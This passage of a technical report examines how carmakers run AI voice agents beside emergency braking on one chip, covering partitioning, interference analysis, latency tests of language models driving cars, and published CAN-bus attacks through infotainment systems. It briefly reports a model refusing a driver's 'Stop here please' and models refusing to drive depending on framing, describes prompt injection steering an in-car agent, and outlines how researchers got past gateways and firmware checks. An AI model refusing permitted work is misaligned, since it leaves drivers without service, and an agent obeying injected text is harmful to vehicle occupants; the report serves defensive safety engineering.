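# Running General-Purpose AI Agents and Safety-Critical Functions on the Same Hardware

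## Why AI agents and safety functions now share a chip

A mixed-criticality system is a single computer that runs programs whose failures differ in seriousness. Aircraft makers have built such systems since the 1990s, and carmakers now build them too. One chip in a new car may run the music player, navigation, a voice assistant and the software that brakes when a pedestrian steps into the road. The braking software is a safety function because its failure or delay can injure someone. Voice assistants are increasingly AI agents, which use a large language model to interpret requests and call software tools to carry them out, for instance by changing the route or the cabin temperature.

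Emergency braking must always have its memory intact and its processor time on schedule. A language model on the same chip needs a lot of memory and computing power in bursts, and its developers cannot list all its possible outputs in advance. The carmaker therefore has to show that the agent cannot overwrite the braking function's data, delay its work, or send the car a command that prevents emergency braking.

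### The car of many computers

An electronic control unit (ECU) is a computer that runs one or more vehicle functions, such as fuel injection, door locks or airbags. For decades, carmakers tended to add an ECU whenever they added a function. *Towards Mixed-Criticality Software Architectures for Centralized HPC Platforms in Software-Defined Vehicles* (Mauser, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), a review of 21 studies, describes vehicles with more than 100 ECUs.

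These computers exchange messages over the CAN bus (Controller Area Network), a shared wiring and message system. When an ECU sends a short message, every other ECU on the same bus receives it. The message starts with a number that identifies its content and sets its priority. The wheel-speed sensor's ECU can therefore send a reading once for the brakes, speedometer and cruise control to use. The basic protocol includes no proof of who sent a message.

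A car usually has several such buses, joined by a gateway, a computer that controls which messages pass between them. The gateway might let the infotainment system (the computer behind the car's screen, audio, navigation and voice assistant) read the vehicle's speed but block its messages to the brakes. Attackers have found ways past gateways, but an ordinary software crash in the infotainment system doesn't spread. The brake ECU keeps working because it has its own processor and memory.

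### Why makers merge them

Carmakers first consolidated related functions into "domain controllers", such as one for the cabin and another for driver assistance. They are now moving most of the software into a few powerful central computers. A smaller gateway in each zone of the car collects signals from nearby sensors and motors, which shortens the wiring and saves weight. Mauser and colleagues attribute the change to crowded data buses, too little computing power, and the difficulty of updating software spread over so many units. A central computer is built around a system-on-chip (SoC), a single chip that holds processor cores, graphics and AI accelerators, and links to shared memory.

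Chip companies most often cite cost as the reason for sharing a chip. A product expert at the Chinese chip firm Black Sesame, quoted in *Black Sesame's Erite* (2026) by the Chinese car-industry news service Gasgoo, said that a popular car model may come with four or five options for the cockpit chip and as many for the driving chip. That makes sixteen to twenty-five pairings, and each change of chip means repeating software work. Horizon Robotics says its combined chip saves 1,500 to 4,000 yuan per car, halves the space the hardware takes up and cuts development from 18 months to 8, according to Gasgoo's *Horizon Starry Chip Secures Designation from Leading NEV Manufacturer* (2026). NXP (2026) advertises a total cost of ownership up to 20 percent lower for a chip that merges a different set of functions. These figures come from sellers and deserve some skepticism, but they all indicate savings.

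The other attraction is shared computing power, which is more directly relevant to AI agents. Separate cockpit and driving computers each need enough capacity for their own peak load, and neither can use the other's spare capacity. On a single chip, both can draw on the same pool. Demand for computing power is also growing. In September 2026, Ding Ke, a senior chip engineer at the carmaker Changan, said that cars were already getting language models with 7 billion parameters and that models with 30 billion were under consideration, according to Gasgoo's *Changan Auto's Ding Ke* (2026). Pooling makes such models practical, but it also means they compete with the driving software for the same hardware.

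### What separate computers protected against

Aircraft designers faced this choice a generation earlier. *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (Rushby, 1999), a report for the US aviation regulator and NASA, described the older aircraft as "federated", meaning that the autopilot, the autothrottle and the flight-management function each had its own computer system and exchanged little beyond sensor and control data. Because the functions shared so little, a fault in one rarely reached another, and designers did not have to add anything to contain it.

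The integrated aircraft computer removed the federated design's physical separation between functions. A faulty function could now monopolize the processor or the network, leaving the others without service. It could also corrupt their memory or send wrong commands to their actuators, the devices that move physical parts. Rushby thought it almost impossible for a function to protect itself against damage to the computer it runs on, so the shared computer has to provide the protection. Rushby's standard was protection equivalent to that of the federated design, and it carries over well to cars. An agent on a shared chip should be no better able to disturb the brakes than an agent in a separate infotainment computer behind a gateway.

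That standard covers only the extra danger that sharing creates. If the processor breaks, every function on it stops, however well the functions are separated, and the remedy is a second processor.

Rushby thought separation had drawbacks even for safety. Engine thrust and pitch angle affect each other in flight, but the federated design assigned thrust to the autothrottle and pitch to the autopilot, and the two systems kept interfering with each other. Engineers compensated by adding complicated modes, and Rushby linked several fatal crashes to pilots' confusion about them. A carmaker could make a similar case for merging braking with steering, but it would be much harder to make for merging braking with a voice assistant, because the two do not control the same physical quantity. The case for that merger is mainly economic, and only the design of the chip and its software can replace the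 lost protection.

### Partitions, hypervisors and safety levels

Partitions replace separate hardware. A partition is a part of a computer with its own memory, processor time and devices, which other parts are not allowed to use. Spatial partitioning prevents one partition from reading or changing another's memory and devices. Temporal partitioning prevents one partition from taking processor time reserved for another.

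Rushby compared two designs for enforcing these boundaries. In the first, partitions are ordinary programs on top of a full operating system, so every boundary depends on a very large amount of code being correct. In the second, a minimal kernel does nothing but keep partitions apart, and each partition supplies its own operating-system services, so the boundaries depend only on the kernel and the hardware beneath it.

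Carmakers have largely taken the second course, using a hypervisor, which is software that runs several operating systems on one chip, each in its own virtual machine. One might run Android for the screens while another runs driver assistance on a real-time operating system, which guarantees response times. Mauser and colleagues concluded, much as Rushby did, that hypervisors running directly on the hardware give the strongest separation, while those running on top of a host operating system can fail when the host crashes.

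How strong the separation must be depends on what it protects. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, uses four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A (lowest) to D (highest). Higher levels require more rigorous design, testing and evidence. The standard labels software with no safety requirement QM ("quality managed"), and ordinary good development practice is enough for it. Partitions must also provide what the standard calls freedom from interference, which means that a failure in one element cannot cause another to fail.

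These levels make partitioning matter commercially as well as technically. Rushby pointed out that without partitioning, a fault in minor software could disable critical software, so the minor software must meet the critical standard too. In a car, a voice assistant sharing an unpartitioned chip with emergency braking would have to meet the braking function's ASIL. There is no established way to do that for a language model with billions of learned parameters. The practical course is to leave the agent at QM and make the partition strong enough to justify that classification.

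### What has shipped by late 2026

Cars that run the cockpit and driver assistance on one chip are already on sale, although announcements are well ahead of what buyers can get. Qualcomm (2023) introduced the Snapdragon Ride Flex as the first family of chips for both jobs. Its design includes isolated virtual machines under a hypervisor and an ASIL D safety island, a part of the chip with its own cores, clock and power, reserved for safety functions. By June 2026 one member of the family, the Snapdragon 8775, was in mass production and nine car models had adopted it, including the V9, Alpha T5 and Alpha S5 from the Chinese carmaker BAIC's Arcfox brand, according to Gasgoo's *Cockpit-Driving Fusion, Qualcomm Unveils Another Major Move* (2026). In these cars a single chip drives the screens and instrument cluster and runs parking and assisted driving on highways and city streets.

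Black Sesame's C1296 is the other chip that appears to have shipped. The company says the chip is in mass production on a platform from the carmaker Dongfeng, where one processor handles the cabin, driver assistance and parking. The eπ007 was the first car to use that platform, and Dongfeng plans more models for 2026 and 2027.

Horizon's family of combined chips, which English-language reports call both Xingkong and Starry, was at an earlier stage. Horizon launched it in April 2026. As of September, the company planned to begin mass production in the fourth quarter and to introduce one version, the 6H, in the iCAR V27, an SUV, according to Gasgoo's *HSD, IP Licensing, Cockpit-Driving Fusion* (2026). The V27 was already on sale with the older design, which used separate chips. In June, Sina Auto's *iCAR V27首轮大版本OTA升级 超140项升级* (2026) described a Horizon chip for driver assistance and a Qualcomm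 chip for the cockpit and its AI voice assistant. The Xingkong 6P, which is more powerful than the 6H, offers 650 trillion AI operations per second.

NVIDIA's Thor is powerful enough to run both cabin and driving functions, and NVIDIA supplies software for running language models of up to 8 billion parameters on it inside the vehicle. But the product NVIDIA announced for delivery in September 2025 was a developer kit, which engineers use to build and test systems before production, so it isn't evidence that any car on the road uses one Thor for both.

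The NXP S32N7 belongs in a different category. It combines propulsion, chassis control, body electronics and gateway functions, and *NXP Makes Its CES Reveal* (Hertz, 2026) places it between the high-performance infotainment and driving computers and the actuators. An agent would normally run elsewhere and send requests to it. *NXP puts AI at the vehicle core* (Peddie, 2026) reported in November that Bosch was running sample ECUs with the chip and that production vehicles would follow from 2027. *BAIC Group and Tsinghua Unigroup to Jointly Develop Advanced Cockpit-Driving-Control Integrated SoC* (Sia, 2026) describes a project at an even earlier stage, in which BAIC and the chip group Tsinghua Unigroup have agreed to develop a combined cockpit, driving and control chip.

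Marketing language also blurs the difference between sharing a controller and sharing a chip. A TechInsights teardown found that the Leapmotor B10's central controller has one Qualcomm chip for driving and another for the cabin (*Leapmotor B10 Central Domain Controller with Qualcomm SA8650 & Qualcomm SA8295*, 2026). Leapmotor's flagship D19, which entered mass production in April 2026, has two identical chips in one controller, and Qualcomm (2026) says the pair covers the cockpit, driver assistance, body controls and gateway. A two-chip controller can keep the agent and the driving software on separate processors and memory, which removes much of the contention that single-chip designs have to manage. An assessor should therefore ask which arrangement a car has before asking about its hypervisor.

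It is less certain how many of the single-chip cars also run a large language model on that chip. Gasgoo reports that Qualcomm's cockpit platform can run models of 10 billion parameters without a network connection, but this describes only what the platform can do. Ding Ke's remark about 7-billion-parameter models was about the industry in general. Several manufacturers are clearly moving toward running an agent and driver assistance on one chip, but there is little public evidence that this is already common.

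### How far to unify the agent

Carmakers and their suppliers also disagree about how closely the cabin's AI should connect to the driving system. The industry's slogan for 2026 was the "unified agent". Gasgoo's *Unified Agent* (2026) compares what several companies mean by it and notes that production cars still keep cabin AI and driving AI separate.

Geely has a vehicle-level agent called Eva that coordinates a driving agent and a cabin agent, with further agents below them for the chassis, energy and body controls. NIO connects these functions at a lower level, in its operating system, where one scheduler manages more than 1,600 vehicle capabilities from six domains. Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, wants a central AI "brain" for the cabin but sees no reason at present to merge its model with the driving model. Its vice president, Yang Liwei, explained that a driving model has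 to produce a result 10 to 48 times a second, while 1 or 2 times a second is enough for smooth conversation in the cabin. A merged model would have to run at the driving rate even for small talk, and Yang judged the extra computing power poor value.

The rates matter for safety as well as cost. A driving model has about 21 milliseconds to produce each result at 48 Hz, and 100 milliseconds at 10 Hz. If a cabin model running at 2 Hz held a shared accelerator for its whole half-second cycle, the driving model would miss between 5 and 24 results in a row, depending on its rate. This can happen even when the models are separate, but engineers can then reserve a share of the accelerator for each, which they could not do with a merged model.

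The disagreement is narrower than the slogan suggests. Neither Geely nor NIO proposes a single model for everything, and Volcano Engine also links the two domains. Its cabin system would condense what the user wants into a short statement of intent and pass that to the driving system. All three designs therefore let a conversation in the cabin affect how the car moves, but they differ in how much they allow through that link. A short statement of intent is easier to check than access to a large catalogue of vehicle capabilities, so Volcano Engine's design looks easier to defend to an assessor on that point, provided that the driving system can still reject the request.

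### Agents in the car and agents in the cloud

An agent competes for the vehicle's hardware only if its model runs there. Shirasat's *How Snapdragon® Chassis Agents Bring Agentic AI to the AI-Defined Vehicle* describes Qualcomm's design for carmakers, which runs agents both in the vehicle and in the cloud. Agents on the vehicle's chip use smaller language models and models that interpret camera images, and they respond to live data from the car. Agents in the cloud use larger models for harder reasoning and exchange messages with those on board. Qualcomm is a supplier, and carmakers may divide the work differently. But it is hard to avoid running some of the assistant on board, because drivers expect it to work in tunnels and underground garages. The iCAR V27's June update improved offline voice control for that reason.

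A 7-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter occupies 3.5 gigabytes, and a conventional model reads nearly all of that from memory for each token, or word fragment, it produces. At 20 tokens a second, it reads roughly 70 gigabytes a second. Thor and the Xingkong 6P each have a memory bandwidth of 273 gigabytes a second, which is the most data that can move between memory and the chip's processors in that time. An on-board assistant could therefore use about a quarter of the bandwidth it shares with the driving software while it generates text. If the assistant ran in a data centre, it would use almost none of the chip's bandwidth.

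Moving the model to the cloud does not, however, limit the commands it can send. Shirasat gives the example of a driver who asks to see the rear camera. The on-board agent picks the matching software tool and calls it through a server that offers driver-assistance functions to agents. The server then triggers the same function that a dashboard button would. Showing a camera picture carries little risk, but Shirasat's other examples include changing the vehicle's speed on a bumpy road and adjusting cruise control when a tyre loses pressure. A cloud agent with access to the same tools could make the same requests, so commands from both kinds of agent have to be checked, even though limits on memory and processor time apply only to agents on the chip.

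## Deciding what the agent must never be able to affect

Before engineers choose a hypervisor or a chip, they list the safety functions, what each one needs to work, and every way the agent could disturb it. The list determines how much separation the car needs between the agent and those functions.

*Freedom From Memory Interference*, a white paper from TASKING, which sells software tools for ECUs, explains that ISO 26262's freedom from interference covers only failures that could violate a safety requirement. The list can therefore leave out other disturbances, such as the agent making the map stutter when no safety requirement depends on the map. The rule also applies to each direction separately, so emergency braking may stop the agent whenever it needs to, even though the reverse is never allowed.

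The list of what the agent must never affect can become very long. One BMW platform shown in the white paper has 150 software components and more than 1,000 connections between them, but only 14 of the components are relevant to safety. It is easier to start from those 14 and list what they need than to ask what each of the other 136 might do. Emergency braking, for example, needs its program and data intact, processor time before each deadline, recent camera and radar readings, and a clear path to the brakes. A safety function on another ECU also belongs on the list if the agent's messages can reach it, even though the agent cannot access that function's memory or processor.

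### Three kinds of interference

ISO 26262 sorts interference into three kinds. AUTOSAR (2024), a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that publishes standard software designs for electronic control units, reproduces the standard's example faults for each kind.

Timing and execution faults make a function run late or not at all. They include blocked execution, a wrong share of processor time, and deadlock, in which two programs wait for each other indefinitely. Suppose a driver asks the agent to compare six restaurants, and the model generates text for half a minute. Its memory traffic could slow the braking function enough to make it miss a deadline, even though nothing has crashed and the agent has done what the driver wanted.

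Memory faults occur when one program changes data or code that belongs to another, or when a program reads data that is only half updated. The software that runs the agent's model might have a bug that makes it write past the end of its own memory. If it overwrites the recorded distance to the car ahead, the braking function will still run on time but make the wrong decision.

Exchange of information covers messages that arrive late, twice, out of order, altered, from a false sender or not at all. If an agent's request to close a window fails, the agent might retry it thousands of times and fill the channel that carries braking commands. A braking function that relies on information from the agent can also fail when the agent sends nothing, so braking is safest when it needs nothing from the agent.

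These fault lists do not fully cover what an agent can do with a valid message. AUTOSAR's end-to-end protection adds a checksum, a counter and an identifier to safety-related data so that the receiver can detect damage, loss or a wrong address. But if the agent has permission to change driver-assistance settings, its request to switch off emergency braking will pass all those checks, because the message is genuine even though its content is dangerous. An analyst has to go through the tools the agent can call and add such commands to the list.

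### What an analyst can assume about an agent

A voice agent and a music player can both be QM software, and the safety of the brakes should not depend on either of them behaving correctly. In practice, an engineer who has read the music player's code can dismiss some of its failures as very unlikely, which is much harder to do for an agent.

The agent's load varies with the conversation. At 20 tokens a second, a 40-token reply takes 2 seconds. If the model first reasons at length and produces 2,000 tokens, generation takes 100 seconds and reads heavily from memory throughout. The load depends largely on the driver's question, so a test with typical questions may miss the worst load.

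Text from outside the car can also steer the agent, which may mistake words in a web page or incoming message for instructions. This is called prompt injection. *CyberLLM* (2026), a design for AI agents that defend vehicles against cyberattacks, includes an independent guard that checks every action because such manipulation could affect even a security agent. Unlike an accidental fault, which occurs at a random moment, an attacker can choose the worst moment and combine several permitted actions.

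Finally, an agent may write and run code after the carmaker releases the car, so nobody can review all the software in its partition in advance.

The analysis must assume that the agent will do anything its partition permits. If the agent can write to a region of memory, the analyst assumes it will overwrite that region. If it can send 1,000 messages a second, the analyst assumes it will send them exactly when the braking function needs the channel. This makes the problem manageable because the analyst works through a finite list of permitted memory, processor time, devices and messages instead of the model's unlimited possible outputs.

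AUTOSAR makes a similar distinction in its operating system. "Trusted" applications may have unrestricted access to memory, and the system need not enforce their timing. "Non-trusted" applications always run with restricted memory access and enforced time limits. A large language model would normally run under Linux or Android rather than AUTOSAR's operating system, but an agent belongs in the non-trusted category.

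Training a model to behave safely and adding instructions that forbid dangerous actions probably reduce the number of bad requests it makes, but they are weak evidence for a safety argument. A carmaker that buys a general-purpose model usually has little control over its training and little access to its internal workings, and the supplier may replace the model in an update. If the argument rests on the partition's limits, the carmaker can accept a new model without having to show again that it behaves well.

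Under this assumption, capacity reserved for the braking function may sit idle while the agent is short of it. *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (2026), a review of vehicle architectures, notes that partitioning also adds significant engineering complexity and limits the flexibility that carmakers wanted from software. TASKING points out that partitioning requirements are often negative, for instance that one partition must not be able to change another's memory, and that it is hard to know when such a requirement has been tested enough.

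### Why the agent should not do the braking

Speed is the simplest reason not to give the safety function to an agent, even one that can understand a road scene. At 20 tokens a second, an on-board model produces one token every 50 milliseconds, while the driving models described earlier must deliver a complete result every 21 to 100 milliseconds.

Measurements with larger models show much longer delays. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) tested Talk2Drive, an open-source system for controlling a car by voice. Whisper, a speech-recognition program, transcribes the driver's words, and a language model interprets them using a prompt written for the driving situation. The system then turns the model's answer into a shell command, an instruction to the computer's operating system, which controls the vehicle.

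The researchers, from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, spoke 30 commands into a laptop microphone, ten each for highways, intersections and parking. They repeated the set for four models and compared the actions each model chose with those chosen by a simple program that looks for keywords.

| Model | Mean delay | Longest delay | Agreement with keyword program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 17 of 30 |
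| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 21 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 18 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s (language model only) | 105.1 s | 19 of 30 |

At 50 km/h, a car travels 25 metres in 1.8 seconds and almost 1.5 kilometres in 105 seconds. The researchers also abandoned a test of Gemini 3 Pro Preview because it was too slow. They concluded that models with built-in reasoning are entirely unsuitable for cars, which is a broad claim to base on one abandoned test of one model.

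Some of the individual errors are more worrying than the averages. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with the request, while the other three models chose to stop. In another case, the driver asked to slow down and move to the right lane, but Whisper returned no text. The system still produced a command to change lanes to the left. That run used Claude Opus 4.5, although the fault began with the transcription.

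Feakins and colleagues meant to show that such failures can happen, not to estimate how often they do, and they acknowledged that 30 commands are too few to support general conclusions. They also warned against treating the keyword program as correct. For example, it responded to "Please speed up" with a left lane change, and all four models did the same. The models were hosted commercial services, so the delays partly reflect networks and remote servers. The refusal came from by far the oldest of the four models.

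Newer models can do more. In *DrivingBench*, a report dated September 2026, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler describe giving four models control of a 2022 Toyota Corolla on a 127-metre course marked by cones in an empty parking lot. Each model used camera images to set the steering, the speed and how long each command should last. The car kept moving while the model computed its next command, and braked when a command ran out. A safety driver kept a foot over the brake.

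GPT-6 Astra completed the course on its second attempt. It took 4 minutes and 44 seconds to reach the finish zone, while a person would need less than a minute. Claude Fable 5.1 got 45 percent of the way on its third and best attempt, and neither Grok 4.6 nor GPT-5.6 Sol got past the first turn in three attempts each. The safety driver had to brake in all ten failed attempts.

Delay contributed to several of the failures. The median gap between a model's previous action and its next movement command ranged from 4.9 seconds for Astra to 22.2 seconds for Fable. When the car accepted a command from Astra, it had typically moved about 4 metres since the camera took the image Astra based the command on. In one of Grok's attempts, the last command came 17 seconds after the last image, and the car rolled 7.4 metres in between. The car stayed below 3 metres a second throughout these tests.

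Ramabadran and colleagues ran only one independent trial per model, because all of a model's attempts took place in the same conversation. The delays they reported include time taken by the agent software around each model. The car's limited steering made mistakes harder to correct. During development, some models refused to drive, depending on how the researchers described the task.

The York and Corolla tests used different tasks and measured delay differently, so they don't show a trend. The Corolla result still weakens any argument that a general-purpose model cannot drive. The stronger argument against using such a model for braking is that braking needs a guaranteed upper limit on delay, and neither test establishes one. A faster model would lower the average delay but might not guarantee that limit.

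The Corolla setup also shows a better division of work. Ordinary software rejected any command above 3.5 metres a second and would have shut the system down if the car had stayed above 6 metres a second for half a second. ISO's technical report *Artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) distinguishes this arrangement, where a non-AI safety function guards AI-controlled equipment, from the use of AI inside the safety function. The German occupational-safety body KAN commented on a 2022 draft of that report in *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, noting that the draft treated AI inside a safety function as highly critical. KAN added that this ranking ignores the actual risk from the whole system, so it is a reason for caution but not a complete assessment.

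Emergency braking can still use AI. Many driver-assistance systems use neural networks to recognize pedestrians and vehicles, and *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* observes that conventional methods cannot formally verify those networks either. But such a network has one defined task and usually does about the same amount of computation for every image, so engineers can test it against that task and reserve computing time for it. Both are much harder with an agent that answers open-ended requests.

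The car should therefore brake correctly when the agent is wrong, unresponsive or switched off. A driver may still ask the agent to stop the car, but no safety requirement should depend on its response. A refusal like the one from GPT-3.5 Turbo would then be only an inconvenience, because the brake pedal and emergency braking would still work.

### Separate chip, safety island or partition

Engineers can separate the braking function from the agent by putting it on another chip, on a safety island, or in a partition on processor cores shared with the agent's system. The safety level limits these options. *Shedding Light onto Safety Integrity Level and Basic Software Constraints* (2026), a case study of automotive software design, explains that safety levels strictly constrain which functions may run together, and that safety properties can differ between the cores and memory regions of the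 same hardware.

A separate chip with its own memory is the easiest arrangement to defend. The agent cannot slow the braking function by using too much memory or processor time, and a hardware failure in the agent's chip need not stop the brakes. The assessor can concentrate on the messages between the two chips and on anything else they share, such as a power supply. But the carmaker pays for more hardware, and the two functions can no longer share computing power. TASKING adds that extra ECUs need more wires and connectors, which can also fail. If a car already has separate cockpit and driving chips, there is a good case for keeping the agent on the cockpit chip.

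A safety island keeps some of that independence on a single chip. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026), a study of safety designs for processors that use the open RISC-V instruction set, describes islands that detect faults, enforce safety rules and move the vehicle into an emergency state. They also run watchdogs, which react when a program fails to report on time. Chips can add lockstep cores, two identical cores that run the same instructions while a circuit compares them.

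An island's cores are usually too small to run the neural networks that recognize pedestrians, so those networks need the chip's larger accelerators, which the agent may also use. The island can detect that the latest list of obstacles is too old and switch to a fallback, but it cannot detect the pedestrian itself. It is therefore better suited to making the final braking decision and supervising the main cores than to running the whole chain from camera to brakes.

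A partition on the main cores needs the least extra hardware and gives the braking function access to the chip's full computing power. The hypervisor can let partitions take turns on a core or reserve whole cores for each. *Jiao* (2026), a study of robots that run motor control beside less critical software, describes hypervisors of the second type, which assign cores, memory and devices at startup and then keep them fixed. In a test with a control loop that ran 1,000 times a second, isolation made the intervals between cycles much more regular and reduced the longest delays. This evidence from a robot is encouraging, but it does not prove an upper limit on delays.

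The drawback is that the braking function depends on the hypervisor and on hardware it still shares with the agent. Even with its own cores, the braking function may have to wait for memory. An assessor has more to examine in this arrangement than in the other two.

Carmakers can also combine them, running obstacle recognition in a partition on the main cores and an independent supervisor on the island. This combination looks like the most practical choice for a single-chip car, provided the island can bring the car to a safe state without help from the main cores.

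The agent should have its own partition, separate even from other QM software. AUTOSAR warns that its memory partitioning does not protect components in the same partition from one another. TASKING estimates that hardware can support only about one partition for every ten software components, so engineers have to group most of them. If they put the agent with the software that draws the speedometer, a fault in the agent could make the speedometer fail too.

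### An illustrative car

In a hypothetical car, a single SoC runs a voice agent in its own virtual machine and an emergency-braking function in a separate partition on the main cores. The agent uses an 8-billion-parameter model and can call tools for navigation, cabin temperature and driver-assistance settings. At 4 bits per parameter, the model occupies 4 gigabytes. If it produces 20 tokens a second, it reads roughly 80 gigabytes a second from the memory it shares with the braking function.

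The braking function needs 4 milliseconds of processor time every 20 milliseconds, or a fifth of one core. In each period, it reads the latest list of obstacles, decides whether to brake and sends its decision to the brake ECU. At 100 km/h, the car travels 56 centimetres in one period. A single missed result might be tolerable, but during a one-second stall the function would miss 50 results and the car would travel 28 metres.

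The braking function takes at most 4 milliseconds when the agent is idle. If the agent's memory traffic made it take 50% longer, it would need 6 milliseconds. It would still finish in time on a core of its own, but if the hypervisor had reserved exactly 4 milliseconds for it, it would run out of time with a third of the work undone.

| What the braking function needs | How the agent could disturb it | Kind of interference |
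|---|---|---|
| Its program and obstacle list intact | A bug or newly written code changes them | Memory |
| A processor core for 4 ms in every 20 ms | The agent's programs occupy the core | Timing and execution |
| Work that takes no longer than planned | Text generation crowds the shared memory | Timing and execution |
| An up-to-date obstacle list | The model holds the accelerator that recognizes obstacles | Timing and execution |
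| A clear path to the brake ECU | Repeated tool calls fill the channel | Exchange of information |
| Permission to brake | The agent sends a valid request to switch emergency braking off | Exchange of information, although the message itself is sound |

Moving the agent to a second chip with its own memory and accelerator would remove the first four dangers in the table. The last two would remain as long as the agent could send messages to the rest of the car.

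## How published attacks went from infotainment to the CAN bus

Even an agent on its own chip can send messages to the rest of the car, and since 2010 security researchers have shown how much an attacker can do with messages alone. In most of the cars they attacked, the infotainment system and the brakes had separate processors and memory. The researchers first took over a computer with an outside connection, then bypassed whatever limited the messages it could send.

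That first computer is often the infotainment system, because it takes in so much outside data. *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (2026) counts 297 vulnerabilities in computers inside vehicles, 70 percent of them in infotainment. Telematics units, which provide a car's cellular connection, account for 9.4 percent, and driver assistance, gateways and simpler ECUs together account for 15.5 percent. Infotainment systems open many network ports and debugging interfaces for features such as Bluetooth, Wi-Fi and voice assistants, and the car doesn't need many of these in normal use. The counts also depend on where researchers look, so the low figure for gateways is weak evidence that gateways are secure.

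### The first experiments

For *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (2010), Koscher, Czeskis and colleagues plugged a laptop into a production car's diagnostic port. They could stop the engine and apply or release individual brakes, whatever the driver did. The car had a low-speed CAN bus for parts such as the radio and a high-speed one for the engine and brakes, and a gateway controlled the traffic between them. The researchers bypassed the gateway through the telematics unit, which was connected to both buses and accepted new software from the low-speed one. Once they had reprogrammed it, it relayed their messages to the high-speed bus.

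In 2011, Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues reported in *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* that they had attacked a mass-produced sedan without direct physical access. Their work answered critics who had objected that anyone who can plug a laptop into a car can also cut its brake lines. They grouped the attack routes by how close the attacker had to get: through an object that someone else brings to the car, by short-range radio, or from any distance. They found working attacks in every group, including ones that used a doctored music file, the hands-free Bluetooth system and a call to the car's cellular modem. Each attack gave them control of the car's other computers.

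A compromised CD player matters mainly because it is connected to the CAN bus. Checkoway and colleagues explained that carmakers connect media systems to the bus so that these systems can sound warning chimes, show messages on the console or receive updates in the same way as every other ECU. They also noticed that nearly all the vulnerabilities were at the boundaries between code written by different companies.

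Neither paper named the carmaker. *GM Took 5 Years to Fix a Full-Takeover Hack in Millions of OnStar Cars* (Greenberg, 2015) identified the car as a 2009 Chevrolet Impala and reported that General Motors took almost five years to fully protect its vehicles.

As a simple check based on the 2010 experiment, an assessor can list every component that connects to both networks, including those that nobody thinks of as a gateway.

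### The Jeep Cherokee

In 2015, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet, as they describe in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*. They entered through the cellular connection of Uconnect, the Jeep's infotainment system. From there they reached the CAN bus and disabled the car on a highway, as *Connected and Exposed* (2025) recounts.

Uconnect's main chip had no direct connection to the CAN bus. A second, smaller processor in the same unit handled CAN messages for it, as in many infotainment units. This separation did not contain the attack, because the main chip could replace the CAN processor's firmware (its built-in software), and the CAN processor did not check where new firmware came from. Miller and Valasek installed their own version and could then send any CAN message they liked.

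Fortune (2016) reported that Miller and Valasek ran the wipers, blasted music and cut the transmission. At low speed, they could also disable the brakes and, in reverse, turn the steering wheel. The ECUs that received these commands rejected them in other conditions, which limited the harm even after the boundary between infotainment and the CAN bus had failed. A year later, Miller and Valasek got around some of these limits with a laptop connected directly to the car.

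The cellular carrier, Sprint, blocked the traffic that the attack relied on. Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles (Öz, 2026, *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected*) and mailed owners a USB drive with new software. Sprint's block worked quickly because it required no change to any car, but it closed only the cellular route into the car. To repair the boundary between infotainment and the CAN bus, a maker has to make the CAN processor reject firmware that lacks a valid digital signature, a code that only someone with the maker's secret key can produce.

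### Tesla and BMW

Keen Security Lab, a research group at the Chinese company Tencent, attacked a Tesla Model S in 2016. It got in through the car's web browser after the car joined a Wi-Fi network the researchers controlled. A gateway separated the touchscreen computer from the CAN buses, but the gateway accepted unsigned software from that computer. The researchers replaced the gateway's software and applied the brakes of a moving car from 12 miles away.

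Tesla sent a fix to its cars within ten days and began requiring signatures on new firmware for components on the CAN bus. In 2017, Keen Lab found other flaws, bypassed the new signature check and again gained control of the CAN bus. Tesla fixed those flaws too. The second attack shows that a signature check doesn't guarantee that the boundary holds, because the code that performs the check can also have flaws.

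Keen Lab's *Experimental Security Assessment of BMW Cars* (2018) reported 14 vulnerabilities in infotainment systems, telematics units and central gateways. Some required a physical connection, while others could be exploited over Bluetooth or the cellular network. From the infotainment system or the telematics unit, the researchers could send diagnostic commands through the gateway to other ECUs. Workshops use these commands to test parts and install software, so anyone who can send them has considerable power over the ECUs. On a BMW i3, Keen Lab found that most ECUs still answered diagnostic messages at normal driving speeds. BMW confirmed the findings and repaired the cars partly over the air and partly at dealers.

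### The Nissan Leaf's boundary processor

A Nissan Leaf built in 2020 had the same weakness in handling diagnostic commands, along with a subtler failure of the CAN processor. Evdokimov and Motspan, who work for the Budapest security-testing company PCAutomotive, presented the attack in *Remote Exploitation of Nissan Leaf* at the 2025 Black Hat Asia security conference.

In the Leaf's design, the infotainment unit, the telematics unit and the gateway were separate computers. Bosch's infotainment unit had a main chip that ran Linux and a separate CAN processor that connected the unit to the vehicle's network.

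The researchers entered through Bluetooth. The vulnerability entry *CVE-2025-32062* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in Bluetooth software from the supplier Alps Alpine that gives an attacker full control of the infotainment unit's operating system. They then used the car's cellular connection to keep their access from anywhere, according to SecurityWeek's *Nissan Leaf Hacked for Remote Spying, Physical Takeover* (2025).

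Two protections on the CAN processor then blocked the researchers for a time. They would also have stopped the attack on the Jeep. The first was an allow-list. The researchers could use the main chip to request messages with contents they chose, but the CAN processor sent only those with approved identifiers. The second was signed firmware, which the CAN processor checked when it received an update and each time it started.

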